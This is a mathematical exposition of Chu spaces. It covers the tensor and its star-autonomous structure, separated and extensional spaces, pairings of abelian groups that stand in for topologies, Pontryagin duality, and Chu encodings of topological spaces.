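The tensor unit I has a single point and has K as its set of states, and the entry at each state is that state. Over {0, 1} it is the 1×2 matrix with entries 0 and 1. I ⊗ B is isomorphic to B because each state (u, v) of I ⊗ B is determined by a state of B. The function u picks out one state y of B, and the agreement condition forces v, a function from the points of B to K, to be column y. So I ⊗ B has the same states as B, and it also has the same points and entries. The dual of I is the dualizing object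 ⊥, which has K as its set of points and a single state. Chu maps from I to A correspond to the points of A, and by duality Chu maps from A to ⊥ correspond to the states of A.

| Chu space | points | states | entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | X | A | r(a, x) |
| A ⊗ B | pairs (a, b) | Chu maps (u, v) from A to B* | s(b, u(a)) = r(a, v(b)) |
| A ⅋ B | Chu maps (u, v) from A* to B | pairs (x, y) | s(u(x), y) = r(v(y), x) |
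| A ⊸ B | Chu maps (f, g) from A to B | pairs (a, y) | s(f(a), y) = r(a, g(y)) |
| I | one point | K | the state |
| ⊥ | K | one state | the point |

### The proof for sets

Transposition gives a functor that reverses arrows, with A** = A. To show that Chu(Set, K) is star-autonomous by nLab's definition, we must also prove that the tensor makes it a symmetric monoidal category and that arrows from A ⊗ B to C* correspond to arrows from A to (B ⊗ C)*, compatibly with composition.

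Let C = (C, t, Z) be a third Chu space. A Chu map from A ⊗ B to C* has a forward function f from A × B to Z, because the points of C* are the states of C. Its backward function sends each point c of C to a state of A ⊗ B, which is a function from A to Y together with a function from B to X. Both depend on c, so uncurrying turns them into functions of two variables. The whole map therefore amounts to three functions,

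- f from A × B to Z, the states of C,
- g from A × C to Y, the states of B,
- h from B × C to X, the states of A,

which must satisfy

t(c, f(a, b)) = s(b, g(a, c)) = r(a, h(b, c)) for all a, b and c.

The first equality is the adjointness condition, and the second ensures that each c yields a state of A ⊗ B. Such a triple fills in a three-dimensional crossword, with one cell for each (a, b, c), so that every line in the A direction is a column of A, and likewise for B and C.

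This description treats A, B and C alike: for each two of the spaces there is a function from their points to the states of the third, and the three evaluations agree. So the same triples also describe the Chu maps from B ⊗ C to A*. Transposing such a map gives a Chu map from A** = A to (B ⊗ C)*. Hence

Chu maps from A ⊗ B to C* correspond one to one with Chu maps from A to (B ⊗ C)*.

Composing with a Chu map into A, B or C changes the functions f, g and h in the same way on both sides, so the correspondence is compatible with composition.

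Associativity follows from the same triples. The points of (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C and of A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) are triples (a, b, c) with different brackets. The states of (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C are the Chu maps from A ⊗ B to C*, and the states of A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) are the Chu maps from A to (B ⊗ C)*. Both sets of maps correspond to the triples (f, g, h), and each entry in both matrices is the common value of the three evaluations, so the matrices are the same up to relabelling.

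For example, when E is in all three places, every line of a 2×2×2 block must be 10 or 01. One corner determines its neighbours, and these determine the rest, so there are two fillings, the two three-dimensional checkerboards. They are the two states of E ⊗ E ⊗ E under either bracketing, and also the two Chu maps from E ⊗ E to E*.

The remaining checks are short.

The tensor must act on maps as well as on spaces. Let (f, g) be a Chu map from A to A′, and (f′, g′) one from B to B′. On points, their tensor sends (a, b) to (f(a), f′(b)). On states, it sends a pair (u, v) for A′ ⊗ B′ to the pair for A ⊗ B that consists of the functions a ↦ g′(u(f(a))) and b ↦ g(v(f′(b))). With r′ and s′ for the matrices of A′ and B′, these two functions agree because

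s(b, g′(u(f(a)))) = s′(f′(b), u(f(a))) = r′(f(a), v(f′(b))) = r(a, g(v(f′(b)))).

The first and last steps follow from the adjointness conditions of the two Chu maps, and the middle step holds because (u, v) is a state of A′ ⊗ B′.

Commutativity exchanges a with b and u with v. The isomorphisms for associativity, commutativity and the unit must also be coherent, which means that different ways of rearranging a product into the same arrangement must give the same map. On points, the isomorphisms only move brackets, swap entries and drop the point of I. On states, they curry and uncurry a fixed collection of functions. A state of a product of four spaces, for example, consists of four functions, each from the points of three spaces to the states of the fourth, however the product is bracketed. Different ways of reaching the same arrangement therefore have the same effect on every point and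 every state.

This completes the proof that Chu(Set, K) is star-autonomous. It uses currying and the equality of three evaluations, and nothing about K.

### What changes outside sets

In a general V, the states of A ⊗ B must form an object of V, and there may be no elements from which to assemble it. The internal hom A ⊸ Y replaces the set of functions from A to Y, and B ⊸ X replaces the set of functions from B to X. Both have an arrow to a third object, which takes the place of the set of all grids:

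A ⊸ Y → (A ⊗ B) ⊸ k ← B ⊸ X.

The left arrow comes from evaluating on A to reach Y and then applying s to B and Y. In Set it sends u to the grid with entries s(b, u(a)). The right arrow uses r in the same way and sends v to the grid with entries r(a, v(b)). The object of states of A ⊗ B is the pullback of these two arrows, which selects the pairs (u, v) that produce the same grid. The object of points of A ⊸ B is the same kind of pullback and selects the pairs (f, g) that satisfy the adjointness condition.

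Real vector spaces with k = ℝ illustrate this selection. Let A have one dimension of points and one of states, with the pairing r(a, x) = αax for a fixed number α, and let B have the same dimensions, with the pairing s(b, y) = βby. A linear function from ℝ to ℝ is multiplication by a number, so u and v are numbers, and the grids agree when βu = αv. If α or β is non-zero, the solutions form a line. If both are zero, every pair (u, v) is a solution, so the solutions form a plane. In that case, the tensor has one dimension of points and two of states, and par has two dimensions of points and one of states.

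Shulman (2018), in *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions*, carries the three-function description over to this setting. An arrow from C into the pullback is a pair of arrows, from C to A ⊸ Y and from C to B ⊸ X, that agree once they reach (A ⊗ B) ⊸ k. Uncurrying them gives arrows from A ⊗ C to Y and from B ⊗ C to X. So a map from A ⊗ B to C* consists of three arrows of V,

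A ⊗ B → Z, A ⊗ C → Y, B ⊗ C → X,

for which the three resulting arrows from A ⊗ B ⊗ C to k are equal. This is again symmetric in A, B and C, and the correspondence between maps from A ⊗ B to C* and maps from A to (B ⊗ C)* follows as before.

The states of (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C can't be listed, so to prove associativity one compares the arrows from an arbitrary object T of V to the object of states for each bracketing. In both cases, such an arrow amounts to three arrows like those above, but with T as an extra factor in each source. For example, one of them goes from T ⊗ A ⊗ B to Z. By the Yoneda lemma, two objects are isomorphic if they receive the same arrows from every T, compatibly with composition. In Set it is enough to let T be a one-element set, and the arrows from T are then the states themselves.

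Coherence was the weak point of Chu's own proof, which depended on the theorem that Szabo never published. Barr describes two repairs, both of which justify arguing with elements. One assumes that the tensor unit of V is a generator, which means that any two different parallel arrows still differ after composition with some arrow out of the unit. The other uses a metatheorem that Jay published in 1989. Shulman instead starts with maps that have several inputs and several outputs, defined by equal evaluations. The tensor of two objects is then the object whose outgoing maps correspond to maps with those two objects as inputs. This property determines the tensor up to a unique isomorphism, and coherence follows.

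When V has no pullbacks, the maps with several inputs and outputs still make sense and form a polycategory with duals. However, there may be no single object that represents two inputs together, so the tensor and par may not exist.

### Equality, order and scalars

The pullback is needed because Chu maps must satisfy an equation. Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica construction, which grew out of an interpretation of logic by Kurt Gödel, replaces the equation with an inequality. Its objects are the same triples, but k carries an order and a multiplication, and a map only has to satisfy r(a, g(y)) ≤ s(f(a), y). The states of the tensor are all pairs (u, v), whether or not they agree, and each entry is the product of s(b, u(a)) and r(a, v(b)). For E this gives 16 states instead of two. Shulman obtains both constructions from a single general one, and Chu's equations are the case where nothing is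 below anything else.

Agreement is also automatic when k is a terminal object, meaning that every object has exactly one arrow to it. In Set, K then has one element, so all the entries are equal and a Chu space is just a pair of sets. In general, an object of Chu(V, 1) is a pair (A, X) with no further data, and the category is V × Vᵒᵖ. The pullback becomes the full product (A ⊸ Y) × (B ⊸ X). Barr thinks the construction ought to have been discovered through this case, since pairing a category with its opposite is the obvious way to make something self-dual, and working out the tensor would have required no knowledge of Mackey's vector spaces.

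The general case can be recovered from this one by a method familiar from algebra. A vector space is an abelian group on which a field of scalars acts. In Barr's treatment, a Chu space is a pair (A, X) on which the pair (I, k) acts, where I is the tensor unit of V. An action is an arrow of V × Vᵒᵖ from (I, k) ⊗ (A, X) to (A, X). By the product formula,

(I, k) ⊗ (A, X) ≅ (A, X × (A ⊸ k)),

so an action consists of an arrow from A to A and an arrow from X to X × (A ⊸ k), the second running backward. The unit of the scalars must act trivially, which makes the parts from A to A and from X to X identities. All that is left is an arrow from X to A ⊸ k, and uncurrying it gives the pairing from A ⊗ X to k.

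The pullback then has a counterpart in ordinary algebra. To form a tensor product over a ring, one takes the tensor product of abelian groups and identifies (mλ) ⊗ n with m ⊗ (λn) for every scalar λ. The same step for the scalars (I, k) leaves the component of points unchanged. In the component of states the arrows run backward, so the step restricts the product (A ⊸ Y) × (B ⊸ X) to the pairs that agree, rather than identifying elements.

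### Sums and products

The coproduct of two Chu spaces, A + B, has the disjoint union of A and B as its points and the pairs (x, y) as its states. At the state (x, y), a point a of A has the entry r(a, x) and a point b of B has the entry s(b, y). This is a coproduct because a Chu map from A + B to C amounts to a Chu map from A to C together with one from B to C. The forward function splits into a function from A to C and one from B to C. The backward function, from Z to X × Y, splits into a function from Z to X and one from Z to Y. The adjointness condition then splits into one condition for each of these two Chu maps.

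The product's points are the pairs (a, b), and its states form the disjoint union of X and Y. Linear logicians write it A & B to distinguish it from the tensor, which has the same points but different states. The product is the transpose of the coproduct of the transposes: A & B = (A* + B*)*.

Over {0, 1}, the unit I has one point and two states, 0 and 1. The sum I + I has two points and four states.

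| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first point** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **second point** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the matrix S. The product I & I has one point and four states, with entries 0, 1, 0, 1. The sum of no spaces has no points and one state, and the product of no spaces has one point and no states.

The tensor distributes over sums, so A ⊗ (B + C) is isomorphic to (A ⊗ B) + (A ⊗ C). By currying, maps from A ⊗ (B + C) to any D correspond to maps from B + C to A ⊸ D, and each of these is a pair of maps, one from B and one from C. For example, E ⊗ S = E ⊗ (I + I) should be isomorphic to E + E. In the crosswords for E ⊗ S, each of the two lines down is 10 or 01 and the lines across are unrestricted, so there are four states. E + E also has 2 × 2 = 4 states.

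Sums and products are the simplest colimits and limits. A limit of a diagram is a universal object with arrows to everything in the diagram, and a colimit is a universal object with arrows from everything in the diagram. Transposing a diagram of Chu spaces reverses all its arrows, so the original has a colimit exactly when the transposed diagram has a limit. nLab's general formula for a colimit in Chu(V, k) takes the colimit of the points and the limit of the states.

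The formula works because the tensor of V preserves colimits, which is another consequence of currying. A pairing on the colimit of the points can therefore be defined piece by piece, and each piece already has a pairing with its own states. A colimit in Chu(V, k) uses both a colimit and a limit in V, so V needs both kinds. Barr proves that if V has all limits and colimits, then so does Chu(V, k).

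Another colimit is the coequalizer, which makes two parallel arrows equal with the least change to their target. For the identity and the swap from E to itself, the coequalizer merges the points p and q. It keeps only the states that the two backward functions send to the same place, and since the swap moves both states, none survive. The result has one point and no states.

### Affirmation and refutation

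V does not have to resemble Set. It can be a Heyting algebra, which is a partially ordered set with a least element 0 and a greatest element 1, where any two elements p and q have a greatest lower bound p ∧ q, a least upper bound p ∨ q and an implication p → q, the largest element c for which c ∧ p ≤ q. Heyting algebras model intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "p or q" must prove one of the two. The negation of p is p → 0, and negating twice need not return p.

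A Heyting algebra H is a category with one arrow from p to q when p ≤ q and none otherwise. With ∧ as the tensor, 1 as its unit and → as the internal hom, it is closed symmetric monoidal. The pullback of p and q over anything is p ∧ q, because parallel arrows are equal and so the agreement condition always holds. Chu's theorem therefore applies with k = 0. An object of Chu(H, 0) is a pair (p, q) with an arrow from p ∧ q to 0, so p ∧ q = 0.

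Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, reads p as the affirmation of a statement and q as its refutation. The condition p ∧ q = 0 forbids a statement to be both affirmed and refuted. There is a map from (p, q) to (p′, q′) when p ≤ p′ and q′ ≤ q, so moving up the order means more affirmation and less refutation. The general formulas become

- (p, q)* = (q, p)
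- (p, q) ⊗ (p′, q′) = (p ∧ p′, (p → q′) ∧ (p′ → q))
- (p, q) ⊸ (p′, q′) = ((p → p′) ∧ (q′ → q), p ∧ q′)
- (p, q) & (p′, q′) = (p ∧ p′, q ∨ q′).

An affirmation of an implication turns affirmations of the first statement into affirmations of the second, and refutations of the second into refutations of the first. These are the forward and backward halves of a Chu map. A refutation of the implication consists of an affirmation of the first statement and a refutation of the second.

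The chain 0 < m < 1 is a Heyting algebra in which p → q is 1 if p ≤ q and q otherwise. In a chain, p ∧ q is the smaller of the two, so p ∧ q = 0 means that at least one of them is 0. That leaves five pairs, which are themselves in a chain:

(0, 1) < (0, m) < (0, 0) < (m, 0) < (1, 0).

In H, the negation of m is m → 0 = 0, and the negation of 0 is 1, so the double negation of m is 1. In Chu(H, 0), the dual of (m, 0) is (0, m), whose dual is (m, 0) again. The three elements of H reappear as (0, 1), (m, 0) and (1, 0), and the construction adds (0, m) and (0, 0). The following table gives the tensor.

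| ⊗ | (1, 0) | (m, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, m) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | (1, 0) | (m, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, m) | (0, 1) |
| **(m, 0)** | (m, 0) | (m, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **(0, 0)** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **(0, m)** | (0, m) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **(0, 1)** | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The middle entry of the table is surprising. The pair (0, 0) is neither affirmed nor refuted, yet its tensor with itself is fully refuted, and its par with itself is the dual, (1, 0), which is fully affirmed. Shulman (2018) explains the connectives in *Linear logic for constructive mathematics* in a way that accounts for this. To refute P ⊗ Q is to turn any proof of either statement into a refutation of the other. When P and Q are the same statement, this amounts to showing that P can't be proved, and (0, 0) has no proof.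 Likewise, to prove P ⅋ P is to show that P can't be refuted. To refute P & Q, however, one must refute P or refute Q, and (0, 0) & (0, 0) is still (0, 0).

The two conjunctions also give contradictions different values. The tensor P ⊗ P* is (0, 1), completely refuted, for every P, because P can't be both proved and refuted. But for P = (m, 0), P & P* is (0, m), which is refuted only to the degree m. By duality, P ⅋ P* is always (1, 0), so the law of excluded middle holds when "or" means par, but it can fail when "or" means the coproduct (p ∨ p′, q ∧ q′). For P = (m, 0), the coproduct of P and P* is only (m, 0).

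Shulman argues that mathematicians who work constructively, without assuming that every statement is true or false, already keep track of such pairs. Suppose two real numbers x and y come with sequences of rational approximations xₙ and yₙ, each with an error of at most 1/n. One proves that x = y by showing that |xₙ − yₙ| ≤ 2/n for every n, and refutes it by finding an n for which |xₙ − yₙ| > 2/n. Showing that equality would lead to a contradiction is weaker, because it need not yield such an n. Constructive mathematicians therefore define a separate relation, apartness, for numbers that are a definite distance apart. In the Chu construction, equality and apartness are the two halves of one statement, and each is the other's negation.

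*Proof Complexity of Linear Logics (2026)* uses a translation, inspired by Chu's construction, that assigns to each formula of classical linear logic two formulas with dual roles. Applying the construction to the formulas of an intuitionistic linear logic, ordered by implication, leads to the same translation.

Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, which he proposed for computers that have to reason from incomplete or conflicting information, also uses pairs (p, q) but does not require p ∧ q = 0. When p and q can each be only 0 or 1, the four pairs are (1, 0) for true, (0, 1) for false, (0, 0) for no information and (1, 1) for conflicting information. The Chu condition excludes (1, 1). Jakl shows that ⊗, ⅋ and ⊸ can be defined from the connectives of logics in Belnap's tradition. For example, these logics have a weak implication, (p → p′, p ∧ q′), which places no condition on refutations. Combining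 it with its contrapositive gives their strong implication, which equals ⊸ on pairs with p ∧ q = 0.

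## What happens when duplicate points and states are removed?

The tensor square of the 2×2 identity matrix E has four points but only two different rows. Points with equal rows take the same value at every state, so they differ only in their labels. States with equal columns also differ only in their labels.

A Chu space is separated if no two of its points have equal rows, and extensional if no two of its states have equal columns. These are Barr's terms. Pratt uses "separable" instead of "separated", and calls a space with both properties biextensional. *Biextensional Equivalence* uses that word in the same sense for Cartesian frames. Barr's older papers use "left separated" and "right separated", while Giuli and Tholen (2007), in *A Topologist's View of Chu Spaces*, use "coextensive" and "extensive". Transposition swaps rows and columns, so A is separated exactly when its dual A* is extensional,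 and the dual of a biextensional space is biextensional.

E is biextensional, and so is S, the 2×4 matrix whose columns are the four possible pairs of zeros and ones. E ⊗ E is extensional but not separated, and its dual E ⅋ E is separated but not extensional.

### When half a map determines the other half

A Chu map (f, g) from A to B satisfies r(a, g(y)) = s(f(a), y) for every point a of A and every state y of B. If A is extensional, f determines g, because f determines the column of A at g(y) and only one state has that column. Dually, if B is separated, g determines f, because g determines the row of B at f(a) and only one point has that row.

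When the target is not separated, different Chu maps can have the same backward function. For example, there is one Chu map from the tensor unit I to E ⊗ E for each of the four points of E ⊗ E, and its backward function lists the entries in that point's row. Since (p, p) and (q, q) have the same row, their maps have the same backward function but different forward functions.

Between biextensional spaces, each of the two functions in a Chu map determines the other. A Chu map from A to B is then a function f from the points of A to the points of B that pulls every column of B back to a column of A. Following Pratt, Barr writes chu, with a lowercase c, for the category of biextensional spaces and all Chu maps between them.

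### Merging equal rows and columns

Let sep(A) be the Chu space obtained from A by merging all points that have equal rows, and ext(A) the one obtained by merging all states that have equal columns. If B is separated, then

Chu maps from A to B correspond one to one with Chu maps from sep(A) to B.

To see this, let (f, g) be a Chu map from A to B, and let a and a′ be points of A with equal rows. Then

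s(f(a), y) = r(a, g(y)) = r(a′, g(y)) = s(f(a′), y)

for every state y of B. So f(a) and f(a′) have equal rows in B, and since B is separated they are the same point. The function f is therefore well defined on the merged points. By duality, if B is extensional, Chu maps from B to A correspond one to one with Chu maps from B to ext(A).

Merging rows never makes two different columns equal, because columns that differ at a point a still differ at the merged point that replaces a. So merging rows first or columns first gives the same biextensional matrix.

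### The tensor of biextensional spaces

A state of A ⊗ B is a pair (u, v), and its column is the grid that u and v produce. When A and B are extensional, the grid determines u and v, so A ⊗ B is extensional too. But the points of A ⊗ B are all the pairs (a, b), and there may be too few states to give them all different rows.

Each of the two distinct rows of E ⊗ E appears twice. The dual of S, S*, gives a more extreme case. It has four points and two states and is biextensional. Since S ⅋ S has 16 states and no points, its dual S* ⊗ S* has 16 points and no states. All 16 rows are empty and therefore equal.

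The category chu(Set, K) is therefore not closed under the tensor. Barr's repair is to take the tensor first and then merge equal rows:

A ⊠ B = sep(A ⊗ B).

For E, this merges (p, p) with (q, q) and (p, q) with (q, p), which leaves the 2×2 identity matrix, so E ⊠ E is isomorphic to E. S ⊗ S has no repeated rows, so it is unchanged, while S* ⊠ S* has a single point and no states. The internal hom A ⊸ B can have repeated columns, so it needs the dual operation, ext(A ⊸ B), which merges them. The matrix of E ⊸ E has four columns, only two of them distinct, and merging the duplicates also gives the identity matrix.

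In 1998 Barr published a proof that biextensional spaces with these operations form a star-autonomous category. For matrices, most of the proof follows from what we know about sep and ext. If A, B and C are biextensional, the following collections of maps correspond one to one:

- maps from A ⊠ B to C*
- maps from A ⊗ B to C*, because C* is separated
- maps from A to (B ⊗ C)*, because Chu(Set, K) is star-autonomous
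- maps from A to (B ⊠ C)*, because A is extensional and (B ⊠ C)* = ext((B ⊗ C)*).

The product ⊠ is associative because, although (A ⊠ B) ⊠ C merges points twice, the first merging does not affect the result. To see this, let D be a fourth biextensional space. Maps from (A ⊠ B) ⊠ C to D* correspond to maps from (A ⊠ B) ⊗ C to D*, and so to maps from A ⊠ B to (C ⊗ D)*. C ⊗ D is extensional because C and D are, so (C ⊗ D)* is separated, and we may replace A ⊠ B by A ⊗ B. This leaves the maps from A ⊗ B ⊗ C to D*. The other bracketing leads to the same maps, so the two products are isomorphic. The unit I is already biextensional, since it has one point and its columns are the distinct elements of K.

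### Conditions on the base category

The objects of a general category V have no rows to compare, but currying the pairing of (A, r, X) gives an arrow from A to X ⊸ k. In Set, this arrow is the function that sends each point to its row. It factors into a surjection from A onto the set of different rows, followed by an injection. The set of different rows is the set of points of sep(A).

Barr therefore assumes that V has a factorization system: two classes of arrows, which we can call quotients and embeddings, analogous to surjections and injections. Every arrow must factor as a quotient followed by an embedding. If e is a quotient, m is an embedding and m∘f = g∘e, there must be exactly one arrow h such that h∘e = f and m∘h = g. An object (A, r, X) is separated if the arrow from A to X ⊸ k is an embedding, and extensional if the arrow from X to A ⊸ k is an embedding.

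Besides pullbacks, the theorem needs two conditions:

- Every quotient is an epimorphism, so two different arrows out of its target still differ after composition with it.
- If an arrow from Y to Z is an embedding, then so is the arrow it induces from A ⊸ Y to A ⊸ Z, for every A.

The first condition ensures that a separated object stays separated after its duplicate states are merged, and the second ensures that the tensor of two extensional objects is extensional. Barr's 1991 version of the theorem had a third condition, that a quotient from Y to Z induces an embedding from Z ⊸ A to Y ⊸ A. This third condition makes the order of merging irrelevant. In 1998 he showed that the theorem doesn't need it, and he gave an example from Banach spaces in which the two orders produce different results.

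The unit may also have duplicate points that need merging. In Chu(Ab, ℤ/n), where Ab is the category of abelian groups, the unit has ℤ as its group of points and ℤ/n as its group of states. Every multiple of n pairs to zero with every state, so sep turns the group of points into ℤ/n. Merging duplicate states likewise turns the dualizing object's group of states into ℤ/n. The unit and the dualizing object are then both the pair (ℤ/n, ℤ/n), just as ℤ/n was both the unit and the dualizing object for the finite groups in which n times every element is zero.

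### Pairs of abelian groups

Now let V be Ab and k be the circle group T. An object of Chu(Ab, T) consists of two abelian groups A and X and a pairing ⟨a, x⟩ in T that is additive in each variable. Two elements of A have equal rows exactly when their difference pairs to 0 with all of X. So the object is separated and extensional when every non-zero a has some x with ⟨a, x⟩ ≠ 0, and every non-zero x has some a with ⟨a, x⟩ ≠ 0. Barr calls such a pairing non-singular.

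For vector spaces over a field, with the field as k, the tensor of two non-singular pairs is already non-singular. Barr proves this in *Separability of tensor in Chu categories of vector spaces* (1999) by reducing it to finite-dimensional subspaces. The main reason is that functionals can be multiplied. If x and y are functionals on A and B respectively, then u(a) = ⟨a, x⟩y and v(b) = ⟨b, y⟩x form a state of the tensor, with the value ⟨a, x⟩⟨b, y⟩ at a ⊗ b. These states are enough to distinguish all the elements of A ⊗ B.

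This argument doesn't work for the circle, because ⟨a, x⟩ is then an angle, and an element of an abelian group can't be multiplied by an angle. Barr's counterexample pairs the rational numbers ℚ with the integers ℤ by ⟨q, n⟩ = qnα modulo 1, where α is a fixed irrational number. The pairing is non-singular. A state of the pair's tensor square consists of two additive functions from ℚ to ℤ. Any such function is zero, because its value at q is n times its value at q/n for every positive integer n, and 0 is the only integer divisible by every such n. The tensor square therefore has only the zero state, while its group of points is ℚ ⊗ ℚ, which is isomorphic to ℚ. Since the zero state can't distinguish any of these points, merging duplicates leaves only the zero group.

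### Pairings in place of topologies

A character of a topological abelian group G is a continuous additive function from G to the circle. If the characters of G distinguish its elements, then G and its group of characters form a non-singular pair, in which ⟨a, x⟩ is the value of the character x at a. Some familiar groups give the following pairs.

| topological group | points | states | ⟨a, x⟩ modulo 1 |
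|---|---|---|---|
| integers, discrete | ℤ | T | ax |
| circle | T | ℤ | ax |
| real line | ℝ | ℝ | ax |
| ℤ/n, discrete | ℤ/n | ℤ/n | ax/n |

Conversely, a non-singular pair (A, X) determines a topology on A, the coarsest one in which every element of X is continuous as a function on A. The group X then contains every character of A. To prove this, let χ be a character and let U be the open arc from −1/3 to 1/3. Since χ is continuous, there are finitely many states x₁, …, xₙ such that χ sends an element into U whenever its values at those states are close enough to 0. In particular, χ sends into U the subgroup of elements whose values at those states are exactly 0. But U contains no subgroup other than zero, because repeated doubling takes any non-zero element out of U. So χ vanishes on that subgroup, and χ(a) depends only on the values ⟨a, x₁⟩, …, ⟨a, xₙ⟩. By Pontryagin duality for compact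 groups, χ extends to a character of Tⁿ, and every character of Tⁿ is a combination of the coordinates with integer coefficients. Therefore χ = m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ, which belongs to X.

For example, the formula ⟨m, n⟩ = mn√2 modulo 1 pairs ℤ with itself. An integer m is then near 0 when m√2 is near a whole number. The sequence 5, 12, 29, 70, … converges to 0 because its terms, multiplied by √2, give about 7.07, 16.97, 41.01, 98.995, …, which get closer and closer to whole numbers. This pair is its own dual. The discrete integers are a topological group with the same elements but different characters, and their dual is the circle.

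Different topologies on a group can also have the same characters. *On Duality of Topological Abelian Groups*, an undated paper by Barr, considers groups that embed, with their topology, in a product of locally compact groups. For each non-singular pair (A, X), A has a coarsest and a finest topology of this kind with X as character group. The groups with the coarsest topology for their characters form a category equivalent to chu(Ab, T), as do those with the finest, so both categories are star-autonomous.

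The category with the finest topologies contains all the locally compact groups. A Chu map from the pair of G to the pair of H is an additive function f for which χ∘f is a character of G whenever χ is a character of H. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1962 that every such function between locally compact groups is continuous, which implies that a locally compact group has the finest topology for its characters. The category with the coarsest topologies excludes some locally compact groups, such as the discrete integers, because each of its groups embeds in a compact group and no compact group contains an infinite discrete subgroup.

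In *On Mackey Topologies in Topological Abelian Groups*, Barr and Kleisli start from classes of groups other than the locally compact ones. They show that finest topologies exist exactly when every character on a subgroup of a group in the class extends to the whole group.

### Pontryagin duality as an exchange

Pontryagin duality assigns to a locally compact abelian group L its group of characters, with the topology of uniform convergence on compact subsets. The duality on pairs sends (A, X) to (X, A). The Pontryagin dual of L is locally compact, so it has the finest topology that gives it the same characters, and by Pontryagin's theorem those characters are the elements of L. The dual is therefore the topological group that corresponds to the exchanged pair. This argument extends the duality to more groups, but it isn't a new proof of Pontryagin's theorem because it uses that theorem.

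The larger category also has the internal hom that locally compact groups lack. For example, the additive functions from the group of integer sequences with finitely many non-zero terms to the real line form a group with no suitable locally compact topology. In the larger category, this group is a pair whose points are all real sequences f and whose states are the real sequences y with finitely many non-zero terms. The pairing ⟨f, y⟩ is the sum of the products fᵢyᵢ modulo 1.

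Tensor products in this category can be very small. For the circle T, the states of T ⊗ T are the continuous additive functions from T to its dual, the integers, and the only such function is zero. The ordinary tensor product of T with itself, as a group without topology, is a very large vector space over ℚ, but merging duplicate points reduces it to zero.

Barr (2017) warns in *Topological ∗-autonomous categories, revisited* that there is "less there than meets the eye" in the extended duality. Harmonic analysis depends on Haar measure, which lets one integrate functions over a locally compact group. Extending the duality to other groups does not supply such a measure.

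The same paper has a stronger result for vector spaces over the real numbers. The category of non-singular pairs is equivalent to a category of topological vector spaces, whether the real numbers have their usual topology or the discrete one. In these categories the functionals replace the topology, as Mackey may have intended.

### Is it the category Barr built by hand?

In 2006 Barr asked whether the category of topological abelian groups he had constructed directly in his 1979 monograph was the same as the one that comes from non-singular pairs. He wrote that he didn't know, had no idea how to approach the question, and saw no particular need to answer it. His 2017 paper restates the equivalence with pairs but does not return to this question.

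Barr (1999), in *∗-autonomous categories, revisited*, had already made a closely related comparison for vector spaces with a topology defined by linear subspaces. He showed that the non-singular pairs match the spaces that equal their own double dual, under either of two dualities from the 1979 monograph.

An earlier paper, *∗-Autonomous Categories* (Barr 1998), gives a partial answer for groups. It shows that the objects of the 1979 categories form star-autonomous subcategories of the categories with the finest topologies. Barr calls the latter categories larger but does not prove that they are strictly larger, though for groups his definitions seem to imply it. If G is a group in the 1979 category, every continuous additive function into G from a dense subgroup of a compact group extends to the whole compact group.

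The group ℚ/ℤ, the rational points of the circle with the circle's topology, is not in the 1979 category, because its identity function does not extend to a continuous function from the circle to ℚ/ℤ. The only possible extension is the identity on the circle, which takes irrational values.

However, the circle's topology on ℚ/ℤ is the finest one with the same characters, which are the integers. Suppose that a finer topology has the same characters, and that ℚ/ℤ with this topology maps continuously onto a dense subgroup of a locally compact group L. Each character of L is determined by its restriction to ℚ/ℤ, so the dual of L is isomorphic to a subgroup of ℤ. The dual is therefore countable and locally compact, which makes it discrete, so L is either the circle or zero. The map into L is then one of the original characters, or zero, and was already continuous in the circle's topology. The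 finer topology therefore adds no continuous maps to locally compact groups. If "the same category" means having the same topological groups as objects, the answer to Barr's question appears to be no.

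## Which mathematical structures can be written as Chu spaces?

The pairs that represent topological groups consist of two abelian groups, and the maps between these pairs are additive by definition. In Chu(Set, K), the points and states are only sets, so any further structure has to come from the matrix. A matrix can encode a topology, an order, a vector space or a group so that the Chu maps between two such matrices are exactly the functions that preserve the structure.

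### Topological spaces

A topological space is a set together with a collection of its subsets, called the open sets. The collection must contain the empty set, the whole set, the union of any number of its members and the intersection of any two. A function f between topological spaces is continuous if the preimage of every open set U (the set of points that f sends into U) is open.

A topological space can be written as a Chu space over {0, 1} with the same points, the open sets as states, and a 1 wherever a point belongs to an open set. Given a function f between two spaces, pulling the column of an open set U back along f gives the column of the preimage of U. So f has a partner g exactly when f is continuous. The partner is unique because different open sets have different columns. This gives a full embedding of topological spaces and continuous functions in Chu(Set, {0, 1}).

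The Sierpiński space has two points, p and q, and three open sets.

| | ∅ | {p} | {p, q} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **q** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the four functions from {p, q} to itself, three are continuous. The identity leaves every column unchanged, and the two constant functions pull every column back to (0, 0) or (1, 1), which are both in the matrix. The swap is not continuous because it pulls the column of {p} back to (0, 1), which is not in the matrix. Adding (0, 1) as a fourth column gives the matrix S, for which all four functions are continuous. Deleting the column of {p} instead also makes all four continuous, because the two remaining columns are constant and every function pulls them back to themselves. Adding a state to a space can therefore allow more maps out of it but fewer maps into it.

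A Chu space over {0, 1} need not be a topological space. The 2×2 identity matrix E, for example, has no column for the empty set. On two points there are four possible columns and so 16 possible sets of columns, of which only four are topologies. Pratt (1997), in *The notion of Chu space*, describes Chu spaces as a generalization of topological spaces in which the open sets need not be closed under unions and intersections, and membership in an open set can have more than two degrees.

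### Sets, orders and vector spaces

The earlier code for a plain set, which *Big Toy Models* (2009) also uses, has every possible column and so treats every subset as open. Manzouri (2018), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, uses no states, so there are no columns to pull back and every function is a Chu morphism. Both codes keep the elements of the set as points. Following Pultr and Trnková, Manzouri calls a full embedding that leaves underlying sets unchanged in this way a "realization".

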